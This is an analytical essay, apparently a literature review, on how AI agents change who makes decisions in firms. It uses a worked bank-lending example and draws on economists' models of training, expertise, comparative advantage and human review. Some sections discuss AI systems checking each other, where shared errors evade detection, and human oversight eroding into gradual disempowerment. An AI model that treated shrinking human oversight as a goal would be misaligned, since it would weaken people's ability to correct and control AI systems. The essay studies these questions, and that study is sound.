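Garicano and Rayo, in *Training in the Age of AI*, work out when this bargain survives by comparing the output of a fully trained person with that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform the AI. If the ratio is above *e*, about 2.72, careers are sure to remain at least as profitable as before AI. Suppose a trained loan officer produces $300,000 a year and a novice who barely beats the AI produces $100,000. The ratio is 3, which is above the threshold. If the AI improves until a novice has to produce $150,000 to beat it, the ratio falls to 2. Below the threshold, training gets shorter because seniors have less knowledge left to sell, and further advances in AI could end the career path. But AI may also make experts more productive. If it raised the trained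 officer's output to $450,000, the ratio would return to 3.

A bank could still decide to do without juniors even when that harms the economy. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, finds that competitive markets automate too much entry-level work because seniors get the savings, the next generation bears the loss of skill, and young people can't afford to pay cash for their training. In his illustrative calculations, automating 5% of entry-level work lowers long-run growth in US output per person by about 0.05 percentage points a year, from a starting rate of 2%. Automating 30% lowers it by about 0.35 points, enough to cancel a one-time productivity gain of 7% from AI within 20 years. Ide says that these are not forecasts. They leave out any new ideas that AI might help people find, and they assume that firms use AI only to replace junior work.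 Some early evidence indicates that employers are hiring fewer young people in the occupations most exposed to AI, but that alone doesn't show that those still employed learn less.

The University of Bath's *AI could mark the end of young people learning on the job* recommends that employers keep giving work to juniors even when AI would be faster. This is good advice for employers as a group, but it is expensive for a single bank, because a competitor can save the cost of training and then hire the people the bank has trained. Ide therefore suggests subsidizing mentoring or taxing the automation of entry-level work. He also accepts that some junior tasks teach nothing and can be automated without harm. But those tasks are hard to identify, since reading hundreds of dull loan files may be how a junior learns to notice an odd one.

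AI might also help train people. A junior could work through a thousand old loans in a few months, with an AI tutor that reveals what happened to each borrower, instead of waiting ten years to see how her own loans turn out. In the example above, the bank could keep its experience at 5 if this practice supplied the missing 0.3 units a year, although it would have to pay for hours that produce no loans. Catalini and colleagues think such practice can bring people up to the current limits of knowledge but not beyond them, because agents can learn to do any task that someone can simulate perfectly. That seems right, but an imperfect simulation can still teach a good deal, and it would be enough if juniors learned to recognise the mistakes that agents make today.

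An AI tutor may work less well if the same AI is available on the job. In the table above, a person who can solve none of the problems earns 0.80 with advice-only AI, and so does a person who can solve half of them. A junior who learned to solve half would therefore earn no more than before. Ide similarly concludes from his own model that AI assistants can make up for some of the skills people failed to acquire, but also give juniors less reason to acquire them.

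The other reply is that the bank won't need so many experts, because AI can check AI. Suppose a second system reviews all 500 analyses and misses one in ten serious errors, whatever their cause. Only two of the day's 20 errors get through, compared with 18 when two human reviewers do the checking. But the two systems may have learned from similar data and so be prone to the same errors. If half of the 20 errors are of this shared kind and the checker misses all of them, it will miss those ten and one of the others. Eleven errors then get through each day, although the bank's records list every file as having passed a review.

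Catalini and colleagues assume that these shared errors are a serious problem, but don't measure how common the errors are. A bank could reduce them by using a checker from a different developer, or by giving the checker information that the first agent didn't have, such as the baker's insurance claim. The bank would still need people to examine some of the files independently of both systems to find out whether two errors or eleven get through. Two reviewers might be enough, but they would need the skill to spot errors that both systems miss.

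## The view that many workers gain decisions

A bank that needs only two people to check its agents' work will hire experts. It could also use AI to let a branch assistant with some training in lending handle loans that used to need a senior officer. In *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (2024), the MIT economist David Autor argues that AI could spread decisions this way across the economy, by helping people with some relevant training do work now reserved for doctors, lawyers, software engineers and professors. He says that this is attainable, but that he isn't forecasting it.

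Autor starts with earlier computers, which he thinks made hierarchies steeper, although many people had hoped that easier access to information would flatten them. He reasons that information is only an input to decisions, and a minority of highly educated experts made the decisions. With a computer, doctors and lawyers could spend less time gathering facts and more time acting on them, so their judgment became more valuable. Clerks and bookkeepers mostly followed rules, which programmers could write into software. Programmers couldn't do this with expert judgment, because experts often can't say how they reach a conclusion.

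AI learns from examples, so it can pick up some of this unstated knowledge. Autor expects it mainly to "advise, coach and alert decision-makers", which would let people with less training handle harder cases. Ide and Talamàs's model includes a similar AI that only gives advice, and it helped the least knowledgeable people most. Autor is also encouraged by experiments from 2023 in which weaker performers often gained most, though these measured how fast and how well people worked, not who made the decisions.

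Autor doesn't expect AI to help people with no training. A video about replacing a fuse box is useful to someone who knows how to handle high-voltage circuits. An amateur may discover halfway through that his fuse box differs from the one in the video, and by then he risks a shock or a fire. So the people who could gain decisions are those who know enough to notice when the advice doesn't fit. Catalini and colleagues expect such people to be scarce, while Autor thinks many more people have the necessary foundation than now make these decisions.

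### What nurse practitioners needed besides technology

Autor's main example is the nurse practitioner, and it doesn't involve AI. Nurse practitioners are registered nurses with an additional master's degree who can interpret tests, diagnose patients and prescribe drugs, which once only doctors could do. Their number in the United States nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022, to about 224,000, and their median salary reached $125,900.

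The nurse practitioner occupation dates from the early 1960s, when nurses and doctors saw that primary care doctors were becoming scarce and that hospitals and clinics were underusing nurses' skills. They set up training programmes and certification, and had to change the regulations on who may practise medicine. The American Medical Association, the main doctors' lobby, opposed them in a fight that Autor calls perhaps never-ending. He considers these institutional changes the main cause of the occupation's rise, though technology later helped. A 2012 study he cites found that electronic patient records improved the speed and quality of nurse practitioners' decisions.

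Suppose a hospital gave an ordinary registered nurse an agent that could diagnose as well as a doctor. The agent might give her a good deal of real authority, but she still couldn't prescribe without a doctor's signature unless the law changed.

The example supports Autor's claim that less elite workers can take on high-stakes decisions, but it also suggests that the process is slow and requires a lot of training. Nurse practitioners also had the advantage of filling a shortage. If branch assistants started to approve loans at a bank with plenty of loan officers, they would be taking decisions away from colleagues, who would probably resist.

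### Which part of a job the machine takes

Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that whether workers gain from automation depends on which of their tasks it removes. In their model, a job is a bundle of tasks that one person must perform, and anyone who can do a hard task can also do the easier ones, but not the reverse. The hardest task that still needs a person therefore determines who can enter the job.

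Suppose the bank employs equipment assessors, an invented occupation. They spend half their time visiting firms like the bakery and estimating what an oven or a lathe would sell for if the borrower defaulted, a skill that takes two years to learn. They spend the other half photographing machines and filing forms, which anyone can learn in a morning. The table uses illustrative numbers to show what might happen if an agent took over either half of the job.

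| | No agent | Agent does the paperwork | Agent does the valuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours a week each assessor spends valuing | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| Training needed | Two years | Two years | One morning |
| Hourly pay | $30 | $38 | $19 |
| Assessors employed | 100 | 80 | 150 |

If the agent does the paperwork, the bank gets twice as much valuing from each hour it pays for, so it can afford to pay more. But it has less use for people who were quick with forms and only passable at valuing. In *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), Autor and Thompson say that this kind of automation pushes out the less expert workers. They attribute the fall in employment to the smaller pool of qualified people, but accept that limited demand could also cause it. In this example, 50 full-time valuers could do the valuing that the 100 assessors did before, but the bank employs 80 because valuing has become cheaper and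 it orders 60% more.

If the agent instead values the machines from photographs, workers no longer need the two years of training. Anyone with a phone can take the photographs, so pay falls towards that of other jobs anyone can do. The bank may hire more people than before, because it can afford to have many more machines photographed.

Who decides also depends on which task the agent takes over. If it does the paperwork, 80 people spend their whole week on an estimate that largely determines how much the baker can borrow. If it does the valuing instead, more people can enter the occupation because the work no longer requires that judgment, but none of the 150 who have jobs has any say in the estimate.

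Autor and Thompson find the predicted pattern of pay and employment across 303 US occupations between 1980 and 2018. Computers took over the simpler tasks of accounting clerks, such as basic bookkeeping. The clerks' typical hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17, while their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Stock and inventory clerks lost their more expert tasks and kept the counting and stocking. Their number rose from about 540,000 to 1.48 million, while their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43. In a separate effect, occupations that gained tasks tended to grow and to pay more.

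They measured expertise by the words in official task descriptions, counting a task as more expert if its description used rare words from a recognisable field. The measure is crude, but it helps to predict wages. A bigger limitation here is that they studied pay and employment during computerisation and didn't measure discretion. Their formal model also assumes that any two people qualified for an occupation would produce the same output in it, so it can't represent one person having better judgment than another. The assessors' loss of discretion is therefore an inference from the tasks that remain.

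### AI built to extend what workers can do

Choosing which tasks to automate is partly a choice about what AI to build. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, call a technology pro-worker if it makes people's skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what they can do. They argue that only technology that creates new kinds of expert task does this without harming other workers. They classify a tool that lets nurses take on doctors' existing tasks as "expertise-leveling", because it helps the nurses but exposes the doctors to more competition. This is an important qualification of Autor's 2024 argument, because other workers already make most of the decisions he hoped to spread.

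They illustrate the options with three imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics. The first uses cameras and sensors to guide "any kid with a screwdriver" through a repair, so the airline no longer needs to pay for trained mechanics. The second suggests tests and procedures to a trained mechanic, completes her paperwork and generates practice cases for her. The third helps mechanics learn to maintain spacecraft, a growing field with almost no workforce to displace.

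Schneider Electric, an electrical equipment company, has built a real tool that resembles the mechanic's assistant. It drafts maintenance recommendations that engineers can change, and has reportedly halved the time they take to write reports. Acemoglu and colleagues expect it to increase demand for engineers and electricians, but have no data on its effect on wages.

They suspect that markets provide too few such tools, partly because managers may want their workers to be easier to replace. Suppose a factory produces $100 million a year to divide between its workers and its owners, and the workers' special knowledge lets them claim $40 million of it. A tool that makes the workers replaceable might reduce the total to $95 million and cut their share to $25 million. The owners would then get $70 million instead of $60 million, so they would buy the tool even though it makes the factory less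 productive. They would turn down a tool that raised the total to $110 million if it made the workers so essential that they could claim $55 million, because the owners would then get only $55 million.

Developers then build what these customers want to buy. Acemoglu and colleagues add that the leading AI firms already specialise in automation, and that the field's ambition to build machines that exceed all human abilities also encourages it. Workers may also resist tools that require them to learn new skills.

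This is a coherent account of how a market could fail, but the evidence that it has failed is weak. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that no authoritative estimates exist and that they rely on anecdotes. They also accept that pro-worker tools might be less profitable or harder to build. Their optimism about collaboration depends on the claim that an automation tool must be nearly flawless to be useful, whereas an assistant need not be. That seems too strong, because a firm can profit from a flawed agent wherever mistakes cost it little, as the bank did when it saved money by leaving loan analyses unchecked. Agents' flaws will also protect human roles less as agents become more reliable.

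Governments could create some of the demand. Public insurance pays for 43% of US health spending, and Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that it could set payment rates for care by nurse practitioners and other non-physicians who use AI. This would build on the gains of the nurses of the 1960s, who also needed public rules that permitted their new role.

### Microsoft's "agent boss"

The broadest version of this view comes from Microsoft, which sells AI agents. Its *Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2025) predicts that every employee will become an "agent boss", who builds, delegates to and manages agents. As an early example, it describes a startup that gave a junior marketer AI to run whole campaigns instead of hiring a head of marketing.

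Microsoft's own survey of 31,000 workers in 31 countries gives little support to the claim that every worker will manage agents. Only 21% of employees, compared with 36% of leaders, could see managing agents becoming part of their own or their team's work within five years. A third of leaders were considering using AI to reduce headcount, and workers who lose their jobs won't manage agents there. Workers and Microsoft, which is a vendor, may both be wrong about what those jobs will involve.

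Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) claims that people gain agency as agents take over execution, and that 58% of AI users produce work they couldn't have produced a year earlier. The survey covered 20,000 knowledge workers, excluded anyone who never used AI at work, and relied on self-reports. Microsoft's *How Frontier Firms are rebuilding the operating model* (2026), a post promoting the report, also announces new features for Copilot Cowork, one of its agent products. Even if the 58% figure is accurate, it describes what people can produce, and they could produce much more without making more decisions.

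### More tasks without more decisions

The junior marketer certainly does more kinds of work than she would have without AI, but she gains hardly any decisions if the agent chooses the audience, writes the message and divides up the budget, and she only presses "send".

Expertise doesn't guarantee discretion either. According to Autor, factory and office workers in the early twentieth century often needed literacy, numeracy and training on complex machines. Yet under Frederick Winslow Taylor's management system, managers planned each man's work at least a day ahead and gave him written instructions. An agent can give such instructions minute by minute and adapt them to each case.

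Ride-hailing apps are a recent example of technology opening a job to more people. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, the number of US taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose from about 289,000 in 2000 to 780,000 in 2018, while their average earnings fell from 67% to 55% of the economy-wide average. Drivers no longer needed to know the city, because the app could tell them where to go. Many of the new drivers presumably preferred driving to the other jobs they could get, so they were better off, but they weren't choosing the routes, which used to require a driver's judgment.

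Similar software can either support a worker's choices or replace them. Empowerment Companion, an AI assistant for cleaners, advises them on tasks such as removing a grease stain and uses a camera to confirm that they have finished the job. Amazon uses its Flex app to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the two products use much the same technology, and say that they differ in intention, since the cleaners' assistant is meant to support autonomy and Flex is apparently meant to enforce control. Intentions are hard to observe, however, and the researchers admit that employers might find it more profitable to use the cleaners' assistant for control too.

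It is easier to observe what happens when a worker disagrees with the system. Suppose the bank's branch assistants now handle loans with an agent, and the agent recommends refusing the baker a loan. An assistant who can really decide may lend anyway, or have the agent work out a smaller loan for a used oven, and the bank will act on her choice. An assistant following a script needs a superior's permission to depart from it, or knows that each departure will count against her in her next review.

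To judge how much authority its assistants have, the bank could look at the files in which the assistant knew something important that the agent didn't, such as the cause of last year's loss. These would be more informative than a count of all disagreements, because a good agent gives people few reasons to disagree. Suppose there are 50 such files a year. If the assistants depart from the recommendation in 30 and the bank follows their choice, they have some authority. If they do so in only one, they are probably just passing the agent's answers on to customers. The bank could also give the same difficult files to several assistants separately. If they all gave the agent's answer every time, even when it was wrong, it would hardly matter which assistant handled a loan.

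It also matters who can update the workflows that agents run, and Microsoft advises firms to settle who has that authority. If only head office can update them, the assistants may decide individual loans, but a few people still control the lending rule. An assistant who notices that the agent keeps penalising firms for flood damage, and who can get its instructions changed, has gained a planning decision as well.

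## The view that human decision roles are temporary

A branch assistant who can get the agent's instructions changed has influence only while the bank has some reason to listen to her. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that such reasons could weaken throughout society until people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes. This could happen even if no agent seized power and every agent did what its owner asked.

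The argument is roughly that agents will come to make decisions better and at lower cost than people, so firms that keep people in those roles will fall behind. Companies and governments would then need people less and have less reason to serve their interests. By the time people wanted their influence back, they would no longer have the means to regain it.

### Chess and the centaur phase

An agent can outperform a person and still do better with that person's help, in which case a firm would want to keep both. In chess, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a 1997 match. For almost two decades afterwards, according to Infobae's *La “fase centauro”* (2026), the best players were teams of people and programs, known as centaurs. Two amateurs with three computers won an open tournament for such teams in 2005, ahead of grandmasters, and Kasparov credited their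 skill at directing the programs. Today no centaur can compete with a program playing alone.

The programs didn't have to become perfect for this to happen. Suppose a program chooses a bad move in 10% of difficult positions. Its human partner catches half of these mistakes but also replaces 2% of the good moves with bad ones. Together they go wrong in just under 7% of positions, so he is helping. If the program improves until it goes wrong in only 2% of positions, and his two rates stay the same, the team goes wrong in about 3%, and he should leave the program alone. In practice he would probably catch a smaller share of the mistakes too, because the remaining ones would be the hardest to see.

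Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, applied the comparison to work in a February 2026 interview with Ross Douthat of The New York Times. According to Infobae's Spanish-language report, he said software was already in its "centaur phase". Demand for software engineers might even rise during this phase, he said, but the phase could be very brief. The cycle took fifteen or twenty years in chess, and he thinks it might take only a few years in programming. He expects law, consulting, finance and medicine to face the same disruption soon. Amodei's company sells a coding agent, so a forecast that agents will soon need no supervision also promotes its product.

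By May he had become more hopeful about employment. Fortune (2026) reports that he invoked the Jevons paradox, the idea that when something becomes cheaper, people may use so much more of it that total demand for its inputs rises. This fits his February remark that demand for engineers might rise for a while. But as with radiologists, demand for engineers can grow while agents make more of the choices.

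Running a firm is only partly like playing chess. A chess program has a fixed goal, complete information about the board and a result within hours. A bank has to decide what counts as a good loan, may lack important facts, such as a flood missing from the file, and may wait ten years to find out whether it was right. Programming is closer to chess because tests quickly show whether code runs, though not whether it was worth writing. Chess is therefore a fairly informative precedent for decisions with quick feedback, such as blocking a stolen credit card, but much less so for who will choose the bank's goals.

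People also still play chess for a living. They choose every move themselves because audiences like to watch people play and tournaments enforce a ban on help from programs. Human decisions were easy to protect in chess, though, because nobody's savings or health depends on finding the best move.

### What competition does to the firm that keeps people

Kulveit and colleagues expect firms with strict human oversight to be at a significant disadvantage, and possibly to go out of business. Suppose two banks each earn $300 on a typical small loan before paying for the decision. The first pays a loan officer $200 to decide, which leaves $100. The second uses an agent that costs $10, so it can charge $150 less per loan and still earn $140. Borrowers will probably choose the second bank, and the first will have to hand its decisions to agents too or lose most of its customers.

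The pressure to replace people can begin before agents are ready. Kulveit and colleagues point out that firms and workers stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over, which makes people less competitive when the machines arrive. Employers also have to pay social security contributions for people and follow rules on their wages and safety, but they have few equivalent obligations when they use agents.

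All this assumes that the loan officer doesn't save the bank the extra $190 he costs. If he prevents losses of more than that on an average loan, the first bank has the advantage. Whether people still improve decisions this much is an empirical question. Slow adoption also protects both jobs and decisions, but only until the first bank's rivals adopt AI, and Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on a sudden leap in AI.

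The baker might also pay $150 more to deal with a person. The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, doubts that such preferences are absolute. He imagines an AI system that matches the world's best therapists, has complete information about its patient and is available at any hour, and he asks who would still insist on a human therapist. That may underestimate how much some patients value being understood by another person. In lending, the preference has a different weakness, because the baker can't see whether the person she deals with made the decision. The bank could employ a sympathetic officer to deliver the agent's decisions, and the baker would still get the human contact she paid for. Customers' preferences therefore protect people's jobs more reliably than their role in making decisions.

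Liability works better in this respect, because a court can examine how the bank reached its decision. If human review lowers the bank's expected damages by more than $190 a loan, the bank has a reason to pay for it. But the bank might find it cheaper to insure its agents, or to employ someone who signs whatever they propose, and in either case liability would not keep the decision with a person.

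The need for speed also pushes firms to hand decisions to AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that firms that refuse to let AI guide their decisions will be too slow, and that attempts at oversight will only confirm that "the pace of commerce outstrips human comprehension". Once agents set the pace of work, a firm needs more agents to keep up. Replacing human managers then seems inevitable, even though nobody set out to give up authority.

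Suppose the bank's credit committee meets every Monday, and a rival's agents adjust their interest rates every hour. The committee can't approve 168 changes a week, but it can set a highest and lowest rate and let its own agents move between them, which is supervision by exception. Speed alone therefore stops the committee from making each decision, but the committee still sets the rule. It loses control of the rule too if it no longer understands what the rule does, for instance because thousands of other agents are reacting to its rates. Hendrycks and colleagues don't measure how common this is. It should be rare in many markets, since a baker can wait a few days for an oven. Where speed is dangerous, somebody can impose a pause, as stock exchanges do when prices fall too fast.

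### Paid work without influence

According to the comparative advantage argument, people could keep some work even if agents do everything better, because computers may have more valuable things to do. Benzell and Fradkin discuss this argument in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, using the analogy that AI is to people as people are to ants. A far superior being might still trade with ants, because doing the ants' work would take time away from something better. Restrepo formalizes this idea in a model.

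In the model, people or computers can do any kind of work. If *L* is the human labour that goes into one kind, *Q* the computing power, and *α* the computing power needed to replace one unit of labour, the amount of work done is

*L* + *Q*/*α*.

Restrepo assumes that *α* eventually becomes finite for every kind of work, including physical work, and that total computing power grows without limit. Because the model starts from these assumptions, it can't be used to test whether they will come true.

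He then divides work into two types, bottleneck and supplementary. Output can't keep rising unless the economy does more bottleneck work or the value of that work rises without limit. Supplementary work is useful, but the economy can keep growing while the amount of it stays the same. His possible examples of bottleneck work include energy, science, logistics, security and decision making. Supplementary work might include the arts, hospitality, customer support and the work of judges. He proves that computers eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, possibly alongside people, while some supplementary work may remain entirely human.

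It eventually stops being efficient for people to specialise in whichever essential tasks they are least bad at. Suppose, for example, that each loan needs one credit analysis and one inspection of the borrower's equipment. An agent uses 1 unit of computing power for an analysis and 9 for an inspection by robot, and the bank's staff can inspect 1,000 firms a year. With 1,000 units of computing power, the agents do all the analyses, the staff do all the inspections, and the bank makes 1,000 loans.

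With 11,000 units, the bank could still make only 1,000 loans if people did every inspection. It does better to use the extra 10,000 units for both tasks, at 10 units per loan, and make another 1,000 loans. With 101,000 units, it makes 11,000 loans, and people inspect the equipment for only one in eleven.

The inspectors keep their jobs because each inspection saves the bank 9 units of computing power. If a unit is worth $20, the bank will pay them up to $180 per inspection. In Restrepo's model, the value of a unit eventually settles at a fixed level, so the inspectors' pay stops growing even though the bank continues to grow.

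The same happens to the whole economy. If *H* is the computing power it would take to replace all human work, and all work is bottleneck work, labour's share of income is eventually

*H*/(*Q* + *H*).

To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, the table sets *H* at 100 and values each unit of computing power at 1.

| Computing power | Total output | Total wages | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
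| 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 900 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 9,900 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

Total wages are the same in every row. Restrepo also proves that they are at least as high as before AI if human skill and computing power are the only scarce resources, although some workers may lose. But labour's share is also the share of output that would disappear if everyone stopped working. A general strike would halve output in the first row but barely reduce it in the last. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but that in the world he models "we would not be missed".

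Comparative advantage therefore protects jobs, and perhaps total pay, but not people's role in making decisions. Judges may be an exception, since their work is consequential and Restrepo thinks it might stay human. In the model, though, it would stay human because computing power has better uses than replacing judges, and that protects their role less than a constitution would.

The model also does not specify what the owners of the computers do. Nearly all income in the model goes to them, and if they are people, some people could still direct the economy. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource and sharing the returns widely. He discloses that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

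### Rich people with little say

Restrepo's result supports a central part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument. They say that people steer society explicitly, through actions such as voting and boycotts, and implicitly, because companies and governments need their work. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour, and consumers account for about 70% of spending, mostly from what they earn by working. If labour's share fell towards zero, firms would have much less reason to make what ordinary people want, unless people had another source of money.

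Governments also depend on people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by taxes on AI profits to states funded by oil, which can more easily ignore their citizens. Elections might continue while agents draft laws and advise politicians on which to pass. The comparison is suggestive but doesn't establish that democracy would fail. Norway became rich from oil and remained democratic, probably because its institutions were already strong.

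How bad this would be depends on whether the loss is relative or absolute. In a relative loss, people keep or increase their wealth but have little say in what the economy does. The baker could receive a generous public income and bake for pleasure, while agents decide where capital and energy go. In an absolute loss, people struggle to meet their basic needs, for example because AI-run firms outbid them for land and energy.

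In Restrepo's model, workers suffer a relative loss. Whether it could become absolute depends largely on resources that his main result leaves out. Suppose the baker still earns $40,000, but the price of land and energy rises until her rent and heating cost $45,000 instead of $15,000. Her wage hasn't fallen, but she can no longer live on it. Restrepo accepts that his guarantee fails when other resources are scarce, but he expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI will use them up faster. Neither side has evidence that settles this, though a relative loss requires fewer assumptions than an absolute one.

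### Taking decisions back

A society that disliked these results might find them hard to reverse. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI to a power grid, which nobody can switch off without immense harm. People would also have lost the skills to take over from AI. Kulveit and colleagues add that the usual remedies may weaken each other. If AI companies become rich, they can lobby against limits on AI. If the state supports people who no longer earn wages, it gains power over them just when it needs them less.

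One objection to this view is that owners and states can still make rules, which are the most direct way to keep decisions with people. If a law required every lender to have a person decide, the first bank would no longer be at a $190 disadvantage, because its rival would also have to pay for a loan officer. Borrowers would probably bear much of the cost.

Kulveit and colleagues support mandatory human oversight for critical decisions, but regard most such limits as stopgaps. The more money a rule costs firms, the more they gain by evading it, and countries without the rule may grow faster. Taxes and safety rules face the same difficulty, and states have enforced them imperfectly for generations. The difficulty is less serious for a loan to a local bakery than for software that a firm can buy from anywhere. Some laws already reserve decisions for people, though with wide exceptions.

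Owners who act alone are in a weaker position than states. The first bank's shareholders can insist on human decisions, but they will lose money and eventually control less of the market. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of the English landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution with most of the advantages and lost power to entrepreneurs.

AI companies face a version of the same problem. In September 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quotes him saying that "even an extra year or two" for safety research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Yet Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI, and that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter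 as they did from 2021 to 2025. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing its systems twice as fast as last year. This fits the claim that competition limits what a single owner can do, but it doesn't show that a common rule couldn't slow the whole industry.

Even extensive delegation need not be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) notes that people may keep effective rights to decide, ways to replace the AI, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. To show that people have permanently lost decisions to AI, one would have to explain why each of these would fail. Kulveit and colleagues explain the incentives that might make them fail and propose measures, such as the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, but they don't measure how far this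 has gone.

The bank can take lending decisions back from agents only if it has people who can still make them. It could keep those people in practice by having them decide 500 files a year without agents. At an extra $190 a file, this would cost $95,000 a year for an ability the bank might never use. A rival could save that money unless a regulator required both banks to spend it.

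## Whether a human still improves the decision

A bank that keeps people in its lending decisions will lose business to a cheaper rival unless those people prevent more losses than they cost. The earlier estimate of when checking pays was generous to them, because it assumed that a reviewer catches every serious error and never overrules an agent that was right. Without those assumptions, reviewing one case is worth

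*e·c·L* − (1 − *e*)·*o·K* − *R*

where *e* is the share of the agent's outputs that are wrong, *c* is the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and *L* is the loss from an error that gets through. She also wrongly overrides a share *o* of the correct outputs, at a cost of *K* each time, and her own time costs *R* per case.

Suppose the bank's agent is wrong on 5% of files, and an error that gets through costs $1,000. The reviewer catches 40% of the errors, wrongly overrides 2% of the correct decisions at $200 each, and costs $10 a file. On average, she saves the bank $20 a file by catching errors and loses it $3.80 through wrongful overrides, so after her pay the bank gains $6.20 a file. If the agent's error rate falls to 2%, the bank loses $5.92 on each review. The table gives the value of a review for more cases.

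| Agent's error rate | An uncaught error costs $1,000 | An uncaught error costs $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $6.20 | $186.20 |
| 2% | −$5.92 | $66.08 |
| 0.5% | −$11.98 | $6.02 |

With $1,000 at stake, human review costs more than it saves once the agent's error rate falls below about 3.5%. With $10,000 at stake, that threshold drops to about 0.35%. As agents improve, people will therefore probably stop reviewing low-stakes decisions long before they stop reviewing high-stakes ones.

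If the agent made no errors, the reviewer would still cost the bank $14 a file: $10 for her time and $4 for the good decisions she overturned. With $1,000 at stake, even an unpaid reviewer would do more harm than good once the agent's error rate fell below about 1%, like the human partner in chess.

Reviewing every file can also hide how useful review is. Suppose the agent is wrong on 2% of files, and the bank has 900 files with $1,000 at stake and 100 with $10,000. Reviewing all of them is worth $1,280, but reviewing only the 100 large ones is worth $6,608. The $6,608 is probably too high, because it assumes that wrongly refusing a large loan costs $200, the same as a small one, when it costs more. If it costs $2,000, each large review is still worth $30.80.

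A reviewer can be worth her pay even if she increases the number of mistakes. When the agent is wrong on 2% of files, she leaves 1.2% wrong and wrongly overrides the agent on nearly another 2%, so more than 3% of the final decisions are wrong. But with $10,000 at stake, the errors she removes cost the bank so much more than the ones she adds that it still gains. Whether she improves the decisions depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, which is a matter of judgment in the economists' sense.

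### Results from before AI agents

Most experiments on people working with AI used systems that only gave a prediction or a suggestion. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. Martech Zone, a marketing website, puts the gap at 0.23 standard deviations, which would be about 2.3 points on a test where scores have a standard deviation of 10 points.

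The same website claims that combinations did worse than both humans alone and AI alone, which is a misreading. Suppose a loan officer is right on 70% of files, an AI on 80%, and the two together on 77%. The officer makes better decisions with the AI than without it, but the bank would do better to use the AI alone. A study that compares him only with his unaided self would count this as a success, while Vaccaro and colleagues would count it as a loss because the AI is more accurate on its own.

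The average covers different kinds of work. MIT Sloan (2024) reports that human-AI combinations often fell short when the task was to make a decision but showed promise in creative tasks. An MIT Sloan article on the same research reports that combinations were also more likely to succeed where people alone outperformed the AI. Presumably someone who is better than the AI at a task is also better at noticing when it is wrong. If so, as AI improves, combinations will start to do harm on some tasks where they now help.

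The experiments behind these results appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, according to the abstract on The Living Library, so they are now mainly of historical interest and offer little evidence about agents that plan and carry out work. Counting only right and wrong answers can also miss the value of a reviewer who catches a few very serious errors. A more recent literature summary in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) describes the ranking of people, AI and combinations of the two as mixed and dependent on the task. It adds that combinations often fail to beat AI alone, sometimes because people rely on the AI too much or too little.

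A firm can assign each case to either a person or an AI. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal et al., 2023), a study of radiologists, found that this can work better than having both decide together.

A lending example shows how this can happen. Suppose that out of 100 loan files, 60 contain everything relevant and 40 depend on something outside the file, such as the flood at the bakery. The agent gets 2% of the complete files and 15% of the others wrong, while the loan officer gets 6% of the complete files and 8% of the others wrong. Either of them alone would make about seven mistakes. If the officer sees the agent's recommendation on every file, and his error rate on each type of file moves halfway toward the agent's, the total is still about seven, because the agent improves his decisions on the complete files and worsens them on the rest. Giving the agent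 the 60 complete files and the officer the other 40 cuts the total to between four and five.

Under this arrangement the officer really decides 40 cases and has no say in the other 60. Somebody has to sort the files, and difficult ones can be missed because a file that omits the flood looks complete. If half of the 40 difficult files went to the agent by mistake, there would be about six errors, still fewer than seven, so even fairly poor sorting is worth doing. Whoever writes the sorting rule makes a planning decision that affects all 100 applicants.

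People also differ in how well they override algorithms. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges who could override the recommendations of an algorithm much simpler than today's AI. When they did, most of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, though a minority did better.

Suppose nine of the bank's ten reviewers catch 20% of errors and wrongly override 5% of correct decisions, while the tenth catches 60% and wrongly overrides 1%. With a 5% error rate and $1,000 at stake, each of the nine loses the bank $9.50 per file, and the tenth gains it $18.10. The average is a loss of $6.74 per file, so a bank that looked only at the average would abolish review. It would do better to let only the tenth reviewer override decisions. This gives some support to the view that a small group of experts will keep the decisions,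 provided that firms can tell who belongs in it.

That can be difficult because some mistakes are never discovered. If a judge detains a defendant whom the algorithm would have released, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have returned for trial. A loan officer who overrules the agent and refuses the baker never learns that she would have repaid. He does see the bad loans he approved, so he may learn to be too cautious.

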